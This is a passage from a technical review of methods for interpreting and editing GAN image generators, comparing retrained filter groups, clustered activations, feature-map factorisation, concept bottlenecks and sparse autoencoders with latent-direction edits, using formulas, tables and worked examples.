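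Other parts of the network also help control a group's region. The swaps changed the shape of a mouth, nose or hairstyle but not its colour, which Karras and colleagues had found depends mainly on the styles of later layers in StyleGAN.

Like the object matching in *GAN Dissection*, the method misses properties without a region of their own, such as age and head pose. The training also produces 24 unlabeled groups, so a person has to look at where each one is active and decide which concept it represents, such as "chin".

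The sorting step has a less obvious limit. For filter j, write $\bar f_j$ for its average feature map over the N images. How well the filter fits group c depends on the squared distances from its maps to $\mu_c$, and these add up to

$$\sum_{i} \|f_{ij} - \mu_c\|^2 = N\,\|\bar f_j - \mu_c\|^2 + \sum_i \|f_{ij} - \bar f_j\|^2$$

The mixture therefore uses only where a filter is active on average and how much its maps vary in total, not which images it is active in. If one filter drew glasses and another drew the eyes behind them, their average maps would cover nearly the same cells. The mixture could easily put them in one group, and the energy-based model would then push them to be active together. Exchanging the eyes between two faces might then exchange the glasses as well. The correlations in the compositional classifier would be more likely to separate the two filters, because they compare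 the maps image by image and many faces have eyes but no glasses.

Sorting by average position works best when a concept is always in about the same place. CelebA-HQ and FFHQ contain aligned photographs, with the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place in each. In pictures of churches, a tree can be on either side or absent, so the average map of a tree filter would be blurry and might resemble that of a building filter. Li and colleagues did not test such images. Their method needs no labels, but the alignment provides some of the information that labels would.

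The swap tests also don't show whether trained filters are better than latent directions. The paper's checklist of what various methods can do includes InterFaceGAN and StyleFlow, but none of the swap experiments tests a method based on latent directions.

### Code, replications and later work

In the abstract on the conference page, Li and colleagues promised to release their code once the paper was accepted. The abstract in the published record omits this promise, and no public repository seems to exist. The code for the compositional classifier is public.

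Without code, a few details are hard to reproduce from the formulas. The published version of Langevin dynamics follows the gradient of the probability P, which depends on the unknown constant Z. The usual procedure follows the gradient of log P, which doesn't depend on Z, so the published formula is probably a mistake. The total loss, which the generator is trained to minimize, also includes the probability of each filter's group. Taken literally, this would train the generator to make the groups *less* distinct. Presumably the term is only used to sort the filters.

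No independent replication seems to exist either. In 2026, the citation index ScienceGate listed only 15 works citing the paper. The evidence for filters trained this way therefore comes from one team's work with two generators and aligned faces.

Later work has pursued the same aim with units other than filters. In *Concept-Guided GAN with Disentangled Representations for Explainable Plant Disease Image Synthesis*, Shams Khoozani, Md Sabri and colleagues train a generator for pictures of diseased leaves, with separate latent subspaces for leaf shape, surface texture and disease pattern. They report an FID of 19.64. They also report that adding the generated pictures to the training data of a classifier for two similar grape diseases improved its accuracy by 10%. This gain shows that the pictures are useful, but not that the factors are disentangled, because a generator with entangled factors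 could also produce useful pictures.

Other researchers leave the generator unchanged. *PandA* (2022) looks for parts in the feature maps of trained generators, and finds a "background" concept in all five architectures it examines. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer of named concepts to existing GANs and diffusion models, and reports that this is 4 to 15 times faster than earlier methods, which trained the generative model from scratch.

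## Units fitted to a generator after training

Li and colleagues made filters more interpretable by retraining two GANs, and the FID of both got worse. An alternative is to leave the generator's weights unchanged and fit a separate procedure to its activations. This procedure can produce new units, such as regions, named concepts or lists of features, each of which may involve many filters. But some of the structure in these units may come from the procedure rather than the generator.

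### Regions from clustered activations

In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) analyzed all the filters in a layer together at each location. In StyleGAN's first 32×32 layer, each of the 1,024 cells has a vector of 512 activations, one per filter. The researchers sorted the vectors from many images into K clusters with spherical k-means, which groups vectors that point in similar directions. The clusters matched the eyes, nose and mouth in faces, and the bed, pillows and windows in bedrooms. The method needs no labels, but the researchers took a few minutes to choose the layer and K by looking at the resulting maps.

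They then measured how much each filter contributes to each region. Let $A_{ncp}$ be the activation of filter c at cell p in image n, rescaled so that every filter has mean 0 and variance 1. Let $U_{nkp}$ be 1 if the cell belongs to region k and 0 otherwise. With N images of P cells each,

$$M_{kc} = \frac{1}{NP} \sum_{n,p} A_{ncp}^2\, U_{nkp}$$

Every cell belongs to exactly one region, so a filter's values of M add up to 1 across the regions. A value of 0.7 for the mouth means that 70% of the filter's squared activity falls in the mouth region.

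To give one face the mouth of another, Collins and colleagues copy the style channels of filters with a high M for the mouth. If $s_c$ is the style channel of the target face and $r_c$ that of the reference face, the edited value is

$$s_c + q_c\,(r_c - s_c), \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c q_c\,(1 - M_{kc}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $q_c$ lies between 0 and 1, and ε limits the total effect outside the region. The program sets $q_c$ to 1 for the best-matching channel, then the next best, until the total reaches the limit. With values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for M and a limit of 0.5, it copies the first two channels, which contribute 0.1 and 0.4. In practice the limits were between 20 and 100, and the program accepted any channel with an M above 0.1. It could therefore copy a channel whose filter had nearly 90% of its activity outside the region.

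A style channel scales a whole feature map, so the edit needs no mask and the two images don't have to line up. In the examples, a bed took on the style of another bed seen from a very different angle. But the edit can also change the rest of the picture. Across 50,000 faces, edits to the eyes and mouth stayed very local, but edits to the nose slightly changed other parts of the face. The FID rose from 4.4 to 5.4 on faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 on bedrooms.

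M only measures where a filter is active. The edited pictures give causal evidence about a whole set of channels, but not about each channel in it. These channels are part of the generator, but the clustering sets the boundaries between regions.

In *StyleFusion*, Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) built on this method to give each region its own latent code. They trained small networks that take two style vectors and predict a separate $q_c$ for each of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps. Each stage combines two regions, such as hair and face, and an extra code sets properties the regions share, such as pose. A user can then change the hair code without changing the face code. This disentangled representation depends on the added networks, because StyleGAN itself has no such codes.

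### Copying feature maps by place

Suzuki, Koyama and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Controllable Image Synthesis with Internal Representation Collaging*, introduced Feature Collaging, which copies the feature maps themselves. The user marks a region, and the program mixes the maps $F_i$ of several images there:

$$\tilde F(p) = \sum_i m_i(p)\, F_i(p), \qquad \sum_i m_i(p) = 1$$

The weights $m_i(p)$ can differ from cell to cell. To move a feature, the program can also shift a map before applying the weights. If a filter has the value 10 in the reference image and 0 in the original, a weight of 0.7 on the reference gives 7.

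The result depends on which layers are mixed. Mixing only the layer closest to the latent vector changed a dog's body shape but kept its fur texture, and mixing later layers did the opposite. If the two images had very different shapes, mixing only the later layers tended to produce artifacts.

The method copies everything in the marked region, so someone who wants the glasses from another face also gets the eyes behind them and the lighting. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using *GAN Dissection* to pick out the filters for the intended feature.

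They report that the images need only be roughly aligned. But when Collins and colleagues applied the method to faces turned in slightly different directions, the noses in particular were visibly misaligned. The FID was 5.4, the same as for their own edits, so it did not reflect the visible difference. Li and colleagues later used both methods as baselines in their swap tests, where Feature Collaging did better than *Editing in Style*.

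In Feature Collaging, the user decides what the marked region represents, so the method doesn't find any concepts. The copied activations come from the generator, but the method doesn't show that they form a natural unit.

A companion method from the same paper takes its concepts from the class labels used to train the generator. Some generators learn a scale and a shift for every feature map and every class, such as each breed of dog. Suzuki and colleagues mix these numbers differently at each location, which can turn only a husky's eyes into a Pomeranian's. They also used the method to turn photographs of cats into chosen breeds of dog. The intended breed was missing from an image classifier's top five predictions for 21.1% of the results, compared with 55.4% for MUNIT, a method for translating between kinds of image.

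### Parts and appearances

*PandA* separates where something is from what it looks like. For image i, let $Z_i$ be a table of activations with one row for each of the C filters and one column for each of the S cells. The method approximates it as

$$Z_i \approx A\, \Lambda_i\, P^\top$$

Each column of P is a part, which is a map of non-negative weights over the cells. Each column of A is an appearance, which has one number per filter and is therefore a direction in the space of filters. A part determines where an appearance applies. A and P are the same for all images, and only $\Lambda_i$ varies. Its entries give the amount of each appearance in each part.

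The fitting procedure sets $\Lambda_i = A^\top Z_i P$ and minimises the total error

$$\sum_i \left\| Z_i - A A^\top Z_i P P^\top \right\|^2 \qquad \text{with } P \ge 0$$

A good fit makes the columns of P nearly perpendicular. If two non-negative maps are exactly perpendicular, they can't both be positive in the same cell, because no other cell could contribute a negative product to cancel the positive one. The parts therefore tend to cover separate regions, such as the eyes and the mouth.

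The appearances have no such constraint. If R is any rotation, then

$$(AR)(AR)^\top = A R R^\top A^\top = A A^\top$$

so rotated appearances fit the activations equally well. A rotation of the parts would generally produce negative weights, which the method forbids. The error therefore determines the space that the appearances span, but not the individual appearances, which depend on where the fitting starts. *PandA* starts from the leading singular vectors of the activations, which are closely related to the principal components in GANSpace. Its maps of where an appearance is present were most useful for the first few.

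To edit an image, the program adds appearance j to part k with strength α and runs the remaining layers:

$$Z_i' = Z_i + \alpha\, a_j\, p_k^\top$$

Suppose there are two filters and three cells, the appearance is (0.6, 0.8) and the part is (1, 0, 0). An edit with α = 5 raises the first filter by 3 and the second by 4, but only in the first cell. A user can also draw a new part by hand, for example to open only one eye. Adding the "background" appearance to an object replaces the object with a suitable background.

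The method's local edits were compared with those of five other methods on 10,000 images per edit from a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ faces. Two of the five, LowRankGAN and ReSeFa, search for latent directions that mainly affect a region marked by hand. The score is the size of the change outside the intended region divided by the size of the change inside it, so lower is better.

| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile |
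|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 |
| SeFa | 5.01 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 5.04 |
| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| LowRankGAN | 1.78 | 5.07 | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| ReSeFa | 2.21 | 2.92 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| *PandA* | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

*PandA* has the best average for every edit. Its lead over StyleSpace is small for the eyes, where the reported spreads are ±0.33 and ±0.70.

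This score isn't directly comparable with the locality ratio of Li and colleagues, because it compares total changes and theirs compares averages per pixel. If the eyes cover 5% of the picture, a score of 1.04 means the average squared change per pixel outside them is 1.04² × 5/95 ≈ 0.06 times that inside. Neither measure shows whether the edit produced a smile.

Fitting took less than a minute, compared with about three hours for StyleSpace. However, the shared parts rely on every image having the same layout, so an optional step adjusts them to each picture when images are unaligned. Strictly local edits also leave related details unchanged, such as the shadow of a removed tree. Editing feature maps produced artifacts more often than editing latent codes.

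A person chooses how many parts and appearances to fit, the factorisation finds them, and the person then names the useful ones. The generator already contains the activations that these parts and appearances describe, and its later layers turn the edited activations into an image.

### A generator with named concepts

Unlike these methods, a concept bottleneck starts from a list of named concepts and makes a network pass its information through a layer that predicts them. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to GANs, VAEs and diffusion models. It trains the layer together with the generator rather than afterwards, but a later method for frozen generators builds on its design.

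For each concept i, such as smiling, the layer computes two lists of numbers, $e_i^+$ for "present" and $e_i^-$ for "absent". A small network uses both to predict the probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present. The layer then passes on the mixture

$$e_i = \hat c_i\, e_i^+ + (1 - \hat c_i)\, e_i^-$$

To add a smile, a user sets $\hat c_i$ to 1. No list of concepts can describe a whole face, so the layer also passes on an "unknown" vector, $e_{\text{unknown}}$, for everything else. In a GAN, this vector and the concept vectors together form the generator's input.

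The training loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{concept}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

The first is the usual loss for the type of model. The second compares the predicted probabilities with labels on the training images. This requires labelled photographs to pass through the layer, so the GAN version also has an encoder that turns photographs into latent vectors. The third is the average absolute cosine between the unknown list and each concept's list, meant to keep known concepts out of the unknown list.

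Ismail and colleagues measured *steerability* by generating 1,000 images in which a classifier didn't find a given concept, switching the concept on, and counting how often the classifier then found it. For eight attributes of celebrity faces, the bottleneck averaged 25.6%, while two conditional GANs, which receive the attributes as extra inputs, reached 8.7% and 9.2%. With all 40 attributes, the bottleneck reached 23.1% and the conditional GANs 2.9% and 1.2%. About three out of four of the bottleneck's edits failed in both tests.

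### Named concepts for a frozen generator

Kulkarni and colleagues add named concepts without retraining the generator. They cut it into two parts, $g_1$ and $g_2$. The first part turns z into an internal code $w = g_1(z)$, and the second turns w into the image $x = g_2(w)$. Between them they insert a concept-bottleneck autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E and a decoder D:

$$c = E(w), \qquad w' = D(c), \qquad x' = g_2(w')$$

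For a yes-or-no concept, c contains two scores, one for "present" and one for "absent". It also contains 40 unnamed numbers for everything else. Only E and D are trained, with three kinds of loss:

- The reconstruction losses are the squared differences between w and w′ and between x and x′. They keep the new image close to the original.
- The concept loss compares the scores in c with the labels that an existing classifier assigns to x. The method therefore needs no labelled photographs of its own, though the classifier may have needed them.
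- The intervention losses apply after the program swaps the two scores for a random concept and decodes the result. One checks that the classifier finds the changed concept in the new image. The other checks that E finds it in the new internal code.

At test time, a user makes the same swap. Kulkarni and colleagues call this an intervention, and they also propose an alternative that doesn't use the decoder. It looks for a small change δ to the internal code that makes E predict the desired concepts $c^*$:

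$$\min_\delta\ \text{loss}\big(E(w + \delta),\, c^*\big), \qquad |\delta_i| \le 0.1 \text{ for every coordinate } i$$

After 50 optimisation steps, the original generator produces the image $g_2(w + \delta)$. The decoder is not used in this process, so they also trained a concept controller, an encoder with no decoder, using only the concept loss.

In the table, "direct" means swapping scores and "optimised" means searching for δ. The steerability results are for a basic GAN on 64×64 images and StyleGAN2 on 256×256 images, both of celebrity faces. The FID and training times are for StyleGAN2.

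| Method | Steerability, basic GAN (%) | Steerability, StyleGAN2 (%) | FID | FID without concepts | Training (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck generative model | 25.6 | – | 9.10 | 9.0 | 50 |
| Autoencoder, direct | 47.3 | 40.3 | 9.52 | 7.66 | 14 |
| Autoencoder, optimised | 61.1 | 61.7 | 7.67 | 7.66 | 14 |
| Concept controller, optimised | 51.1 | 68.0 | 7.65 | 7.66 | 6 |

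The controller's advantage over direct edits (51.1% versus 47.3% on the basic GAN) comes partly from the search, which adapts to each image. When both methods use the search, the autoencoder is better on the basic GAN but worse on StyleGAN2. The controller did better in seven of the nine combinations of generator and data set. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to its simpler training, since the autoencoder is trained on several objectives at once.

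The figures for the earlier model come from its own paper, because Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't reproduce them with the released code. Results also differed between concepts in ways the average doesn't show. On the basic GAN, the earlier model succeeded more often for "male" than direct edits with the autoencoder did (53.7% against 35.0%), but less often for an open mouth (8.2% against 51.3%).

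Each method's FID should be compared with that of the generator it started from. The earlier model added only 0.1 to its generator's FID, while the autoencoder added 1.86 even before anyone edited an image. Optimised edits left the FID almost unchanged because the original generator generates the image from a slightly altered code.

The savings in training time also depend on already having a trained generator. Code for the StyleGAN2 version of the earlier model wasn't available, so Kulkarni and colleagues used the 50 hours needed to train an ordinary StyleGAN2 as its training time. The generator that the new methods freeze also had to be trained. Adding 50 hours for that would bring the totals to 64 hours for the autoencoder and 56 for the controller.

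The autoencoder becomes part of a new generator, because every image the new generator makes in its normal mode passes through the autoencoder's concepts. The controller only reads the internal code and helps find an edit. The generator produces exactly the same images without the controller, so the controller's concepts don't explain how the generator produces them.

The controller closely resembles InterFaceGAN, which fits a linear boundary in the latent space, but the controller is non-linear, so its direction can vary from face to face. If its score were linear, with normal n, the best change within the limit would add 0.1 to each coordinate where n is positive and subtract 0.1 where n is negative, giving the same direction for every image.

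### Who defines the concepts

A person chooses the list of concepts, but the classifier that supplies the labels determines what each name means in practice. For StyleGAN2, Kulkarni and colleagues compared CLIP, which matches images to text and needs only the concepts' names, with classifiers trained on labelled photographs. Switching to CLIP lowered steerability from 40.3% to 20.6% for direct edits and from 61.7% to 29.2% for optimised ones. Improving CLIP with 128 labelled photographs raised the optimised result to 38.7% but hardly helped direct edits.

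The searches for δ resemble adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an input so that a network gives the wrong output. An edit might therefore change the encoder's output without visibly changing the image. To guard against this, Kulkarni and colleagues scored the edited images with separate classifiers and asked people to judge two of the concepts. For the controller on StyleGAN2, the classifier and the people each detected a smile in 77.4% of the edited images. For "female", the rates were only 26.9% for the classifier and 19.9% for the people.

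Steerability doesn't measure side effects, so an edit that adds a smile but also changes the hair colour counts as a complete success. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge this, and they saw hair or skin colour change in some of their images when they pushed a concept beyond its normal range. Attribute Dependency would have captured at least some of these changes.

*VisCoIN*, which Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) describe in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, takes its concepts from an image classifier. A small network translates them into the latent space of a frozen generator, so a user can increase one concept, such as a bird's yellow head, and see the new image. The concepts needn't match any unit inside the generator, which only displays them. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead builds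 a concept bottleneck on the latent codes of a StyleGAN. The paper cites the disentanglement of these codes as a reason for choosing StyleGAN, so entanglement among correlated attributes could weaken the concepts the model learns.

### How information bypasses the named concepts

A concept layer can predict every concept correctly while the generator relies on other information to draw them. The unknown list in the model by Ismail and colleagues provides one route. Suppose s is 1 for a smiling face and −1 for a neutral one, and the layer produces

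$$e_{\text{smile}} = (s, 0), \qquad e_{\text{unknown}} = (0, s)$$

The two lists are perpendicular, so the third loss is zero, but both contain information about the smile. If later layers use only the unknown list, changing the smile concept doesn't change the image. Perpendicular lists can therefore contain the same information, just as moving along one latent direction can change the attribute assigned to a perpendicular one.

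The opposite problem is that a named concept's list can contain information about more than that concept. The lists for "present" and "absent" both depend on the input, so the smile list could also contain the hair colour. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) contrasts two kinds of training. An ordinary bottleneck is trained to predict the concept from its part of the code, which ensures that this part contains the concept but doesn't exclude anything else. A "minimal" bottleneck is also trained to predict that part of the code from the concept. If this second prediction were always exact, the smile's part of the code couldn't also contain the hair colour.

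In the autoencoder for StyleGAN2, eight yes-or-no concepts take up 16 numbers and the unnamed part takes up 40. Kulkarni and colleagues looked at images that strongly activated individual unnamed numbers and recognised sunglasses for one and earrings for another. Neither was on their list of concepts, so these numbers stored information that the named part left out, as intended. Training with the intervention losses changes a listed concept's scores, holds the unnamed numbers fixed and still requires the picture to change, which discourages the unnamed part from also storing the listed concepts. These losses helped most when the labels were poor, raising steerability from 6.5% to 20.6% with CLIP but only from 38.7% to 40.3% with the supervised classifiers.

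Even the 16 named scores can carry extra information. They are real numbers, so the encoder could use small differences in the smile score to record something else about the face. Optimised edits bypass the whole layer, since the changed code goes straight to $g_2$. These edits can be useful, but their success isn't evidence that the bottleneck controls the picture.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Mueller and colleagues fitted to language models, look for concepts without a list of names. *From Flat to Hierarchical* gives a general definition. For a list of activations x with m numbers, the encoder computes a code z with p numbers, usually many more than m, and the decoder rebuilds the activations:

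$$z = \Pi\big(W^\top (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b\big), \qquad \hat x = D z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

W, D, b and $b_{\text{pre}}$ are learned. The function Π makes the code sparse, for example by setting negative values to zero or by keeping only the k largest. Each column of D is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) sets out, training minimises

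$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\, R(z) + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

where R penalises codes with many or large non-zero entries, and the last term can reduce the number of features that are never active.

Because p can exceed m, such a code can in principle separate features in superposition. In the earlier example, smile, glasses and hat share two filters. A face with a smile and glasses has the activations (1, 0), and the code (1, 1, 0) rebuilds them exactly. But an encoder that reads the features the way that example did gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rebuilds the activations at only half their size.

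*From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces this encoder with one that works in steps. Each step finds the feature that best matches what is left of the activations and subtracts its contribution. In the example, four steps give about 0.88 for the smile and 0.94 for the glasses, and both values approach 1 with more steps. The paper is mainly about concepts arranged in a hierarchy. In its tests on artificial data with a known hierarchy, standard sparse autoencoders couldn't represent the structure faithfully, and the stepwise version did better.

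Sparse autoencoders fitted to a trained GAN seem to be rare, if any exist. Some researchers have built sparsity into the generator instead. *Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network* (2019) sets all but the K largest activations in each layer to zero. *Self Sparse Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) trains a generator to use only some of its filters. In both cases the sparse units are the generator's own activations, so a layer can't have more sparse units than activations.

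Sparse autoencoders have also been applied to other generators. *SALVE* (2025), a paper on using them to edit networks, cites *One-step is enough* as applying them to text-to-image diffusion models. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits them to the compressed codes used in generating sound, then trains linear maps from the sparse features to pitch, loudness and timbre. The researchers choose these acoustic concepts to name the features that the autoencoder finds.

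A sparse autoencoder could also be trained on a GAN, using the 512 activations at each cell of a StyleGAN layer as x. Each feature would then have a map showing where it is active. *PandA* is similar in that its appearances are also directions in the space of filters, but it can't have more appearances than filters, and every appearance can contribute at every location. A sparse autoencoder could have thousands of features and use only a few at each cell.

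The features would still belong to the added model until someone tested them in the generator. Mueller and colleagues found in language models that raising a feature which predicted one concept often changed other concepts even more. The features can also vary between training runs, as Paulo and Belrose reported in "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features", a 2025 paper that *SALVE* cites. If two runs on the same generator produced different features, at least some of the differences would come from the autoencoder's training.

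## Latent directions and filter-level concepts compared

People may move a latent code along a direction or change a few feature maps to get the same result, such as removing the glasses from a face. The two kinds of edit differ in how much of the generator's computation they change and in what a person needs to find them. Style channels fall in between, since each is one coordinate of a latent space and most scale the feature map of one filter.

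| Question | Latent direction | Style channel | Filter or group of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can an edit change? | Anything in the image, because the new code reaches every layer | One feature map at all locations, often with a visible effect in one region | Chosen feature maps, at chosen locations if the user wants |
| How many parts carry one concept? | One vector, usually with weight on all 512 coordinates | One for grey hair, four for eyeglasses, eight for bangs, several for "young" | Sets of 20 in *GAN Dissection*; about 21 per group in the GANs of Li and colleagues |
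| What labels or human choices does it need? | InterFaceGAN: 20,000 faces with extreme classifier scores per attribute. GANSpace and SeFa: no labels, but a person picks and names the directions | 10 to 30 example images, then a person checks the top channels | *GAN Dissection*: a segmentation network. Li and colleagues: aligned photographs and a person who names the groups |
| Does the generator need retraining? | No | No | *GAN Dissection*: no. Li and colleagues: yes, and the FID rose from 12.86 to 18.81 (StyleGAN) and from 41.81 to 56.74 (BigGAN) |
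| How do researchers measure side effects? | Changes in other attributes, according to classifiers | Changes in other attributes, according to classifiers | Mainly changes in pixels outside the edited part |
| Does the unit depend on the choice of basis? | The effect of a given direction doesn't, but the search for one often does | Yes, it is tied to the generator's own channels | Yes, it is tied to the generator's own filters |

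### Sliders and swaps

The number of parts per concept depends on whether one counts the numbers changed inside the generator or the numbers the user chooses. A direction changes hundreds of numbers, but the user chooses only one, the strength α. When Li and colleagues swap a mouth, they copy about 21 feature maps of 1,024 cells each from another face, or more than 21,000 numbers. The user doesn't set these numbers but has to supply the other face.

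In *Optimizing Latent Space Directions For GAN-based Local Image Editing*, Pajouheshgar, Zhang and Süsstrunk (2021) make a basic division between editing methods that move the latent code of a single image and those that compose an image from two. They count the need for a second image as a disadvantage. Moving along a direction can make a mouth gradually wider, but a swap from a second image can give a face one particular mouth that would be hard to describe with a slider. Filter edits don't always require a second image, though, since *GAN Dissection* removes an object by setting its filters to zero.

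### How the choice of basis matters

The coordinates of Z are no better than random directions, by the rotation argument, as Härkönen and colleagues also point out. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* shows, on a GAN trained on handwritten digits, that a random direction typically changes several factors at once. Finding a useful direction therefore requires a search, which can depend on how one measures distance.

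Suppose W had two coordinates and the boundary between young and old faces were $w_1 + w_2 = 0$. InterFaceGAN would edit along the normal, (1, 1). Now stretch the first coordinate, so that $u_1 = 2w_1$ and $u_2 = w_2$, and let the generator undo the stretch in its first step. It still produces the same images, but the boundary becomes

$$\frac{u_1}{2} + u_2 = 0$$

and its normal is (1, 2). In the old coordinates, a step along (1, 2) is a step along (0.5, 2), or four times as far in the second coordinate as in the first. The same method has found a different edit in what is effectively the same generator. Principal components change under such a stretch too.

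The Gaussian distribution provides a natural scale in Z. In W, dividing each principal coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting the boundary would make the result independent of the original scale.

Filters leave less freedom in the choice of basis than latent directions do. One can reorder filters or multiply them by positive numbers, but the non-linear function after each convolution rules out a general rotation. The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* suggests that individual filters are also easier to interpret than rotated combinations of them, but a basis that separates objects well may not isolate an attribute such as age.

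### Making a face older

A latent direction can control a face's apparent age with one slider. When Shen and colleagues measured this edit in StyleGAN's W space, it made faces look older but also tended to add glasses.

Changing only the style channels for wrinkles and grey hair should avoid this leak. But Wu and colleagues left combinations of channels for future work, so nobody seems to have measured how natural such a face would look. The face would also lack any signs of age that have no known channel.

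The filters that Li and colleagues trained can't easily make a face look older. In their comparison of editing methods, they mark their own as unable to change global attributes such as age. One could swap in an older person's face, but whole-face swaps usually carry over the source's identity, so the result would look like a different person. Swapping the hair wouldn't turn it grey either, because the swaps change shape, not colour.

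A single filter can sometimes control a property spread over the face. Wu and colleagues found a single style channel for gender, in a layer with 32×32 feature maps. In their examples, adjusting this channel changed the apparent gender without affecting the hairstyle. A filter early enough in the network can influence many features that later layers produce.

### Changing only the shape of a mouth

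Filters work best on this task, which requires copying shape without colour. The swaps tested by Li and colleagues did this, and they produced recognisable new mouths while changing little in the rest of the face. The user still has to find a face with the right mouth. Blending the two sets of feature maps would probably give intermediate shapes, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

Ordinary directions usually change more than the mouth, but this isn't inevitable. Pajouheshgar and colleagues search for a direction d that changes the feature maps mainly inside a chosen region. Let r(p) be the activations at location p before the edit and $r_d(p)$ those after it. A segmentation network outlines the mouth in both images, and m(p) is the average of the two masks. For each layer, the score is

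$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\sum_p m(p)\,\|r(p) - r_d(p)\|^2}{\sum_p \|r(p) - r_d(p)\|^2}$$

If the squared changes total 100 and those inside the mouth total 80, the score is 0.8. The method adds the scores of all intermediate layers and adjusts d to maximise the total. This takes about two minutes per region on one GPU and works in any of StyleGAN's latent spaces. To find several directions for the same region, the method penalises correlated ones.

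In their example pictures, Pajouheshgar and colleagues' edits to mouths and hair stayed coherent at strengths where changing single style channels distorted the face. They give no numbers for this comparison. They attribute the distortion to Wu and colleagues' use of gradients to choose local channels, because gradients describe only small changes.

A latent direction can therefore act locally, but this one is local because it relies on feature maps and a segmentation network, which *GAN Dissection* also uses. The score also improves with any change inside the mouth, including a change of lip colour. Limiting the edit to earlier layers would favour changes in shape over changes in colour, but a person would still have to check the result.

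In their published tables, Li and colleagues mark InterFaceGAN as able to edit local attributes, while Pajouheshgar and colleagues mark it as unable to make local edits. Both can be right, because InterFaceGAN can edit an attribute of one part of the face, such as smiling, but a step along the smile direction can also change other parts.

Perfect locality isn't always desirable, since opening a mouth should also move the jaw. Collins and colleagues found that their nose edits slightly changed the rest of the face, and described this as a trade-off between controlling single parts and keeping the whole plausible.

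### Removing glasses without changing the age

Shen and colleagues measured the opposite edit in ProGAN, adding glasses, which also made people look older. Subtracting the age component largely fixed this in their example images. Removing glasses may be harder than adding them, because the generator has to draw the skin and eyebrows that the frames covered.

Four style channels control glasses in StyleGAN2, and lowering the right one could remove them without a correction. Wu and colleagues list gender, wrinkles and beards as attributes related to glasses, but their measurements of side effects cover only gender, grey hair and lipstick. The glasses channels plausibly do not affect age, but no one has published a figure for this.

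In principle, filters have the advantage that an edit to the feature maps around the eyes leaves the forehead and hair unchanged, however strongly glasses and age are correlated. But the lines at the corners of the eyes occupy the same cells as the frames of the glasses, so editing the glasses can change those lines too. In Li and colleagues' 128×128 StyleGAN, each cell of the edited layer corresponds to 4×4 pixels. If their method has put glasses and eyes in the same group, replacing that group would also replace the person's eyes with someone else's.

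Tousi and colleagues accidentally removed glasses when they ablated filters to repair backgrounds. This is the closest evidence for removal by filters. It shows that ablation can remove glasses, but not that it can do so cleanly or on purpose.

### The case for each

Directions suit properties that must change consistently across the image. In ordinary sampling, every layer of StyleGAN2 receives the same w, and the generator is trained to produce skin, hair and face shape that fit together. A moderate step in W therefore tends to change all of them together, whereas someone editing filters has to coordinate the changes by hand. This is a strong reason to use directions for age or lighting, but the same mechanism explains why an edit that increases age can also add glasses.

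Filters are suited to editing things at specific locations in an image. In a picture of a house with five windows, one latent direction might enlarge all the windows, but it can't change only the second from the left. A feature map has separate values at each window, so the user can change one and leave the other four unchanged. *PandA* uses these local values to enlarge only one eye in a face. Faces like this are rare in photographs and may be nearly absent from W. Zhou lists aligning latent space with image regions as an open problem for methods that use labels.

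### Why the published scores can't be ranked

Attribute Dependency, the locality ratio and steerability measure different things. Suppose one edit adds a smile to 60 of 100 faces and changes no pixels outside the mouth, but the new mouths make people look younger. Another adds a smile to 95 faces and slightly brightens the background. The first edit scores better on the locality ratio. The second scores better on steerability because it succeeds more often, and probably also on Attribute Dependency, whose classifiers detect attributes such as age but not background brightness.

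The measures also treat failure differently. When Wu and colleagues match edits by their effect on the target attribute, they discard images where 20 attempts don't find a suitable strength. They then compare the methods only on images where every method succeeded. This is a sensible way to compare side effects, but an edit that fails on half of all faces could still score well. Steerability counts those failures but ignores side effects. Kulkarni and colleagues say their optimised edits change other concepts less than direct edits do, but they report no score for this.

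The experiments have little else in common.

| Measure | Generators | Image size (pixels) | What the edits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute Dependency | StyleGAN2 | 1024×1024 | Gender, grey hair, lipstick |
| Locality ratio | StyleGAN and BigGAN | 128×128 and 64×64 | Mouth, eyes, chin |
| Steerability on faces | Several GANs and diffusion models | Mostly 64×64 and 256×256 | Eight attributes, including smiling, gender and lipstick |

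The same method, scored with the same measure, gives very different results on different generators. Direct edits with the concept autoencoder of Kulkarni and colleagues had 47.3% steerability on a basic GAN for faces and 10.5% on a StyleGAN2 for birds. If two methods were tested on different generators and data, a gap of that size would be weak evidence that one method is better.

### The closest existing comparison

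A brief search of the literature up to 2026 found no study that tests latent directions and trained filters on the same generator with the same measure. *PandA* comes closest. It compares the locality of edits made with GANSpace and SeFa directions, style channels, and its own factors of the feature maps. Its own factors gave the most local edits.

A further test compared the feature-map factors with style channels on six finer edits, such as lighter eyebrows and a sideways glance, with 1,000 images each. The change outside the intended region was 0.41 to 0.80 times the change inside it for the feature-map factors, and 1.50 to 2.52 times for style channels.

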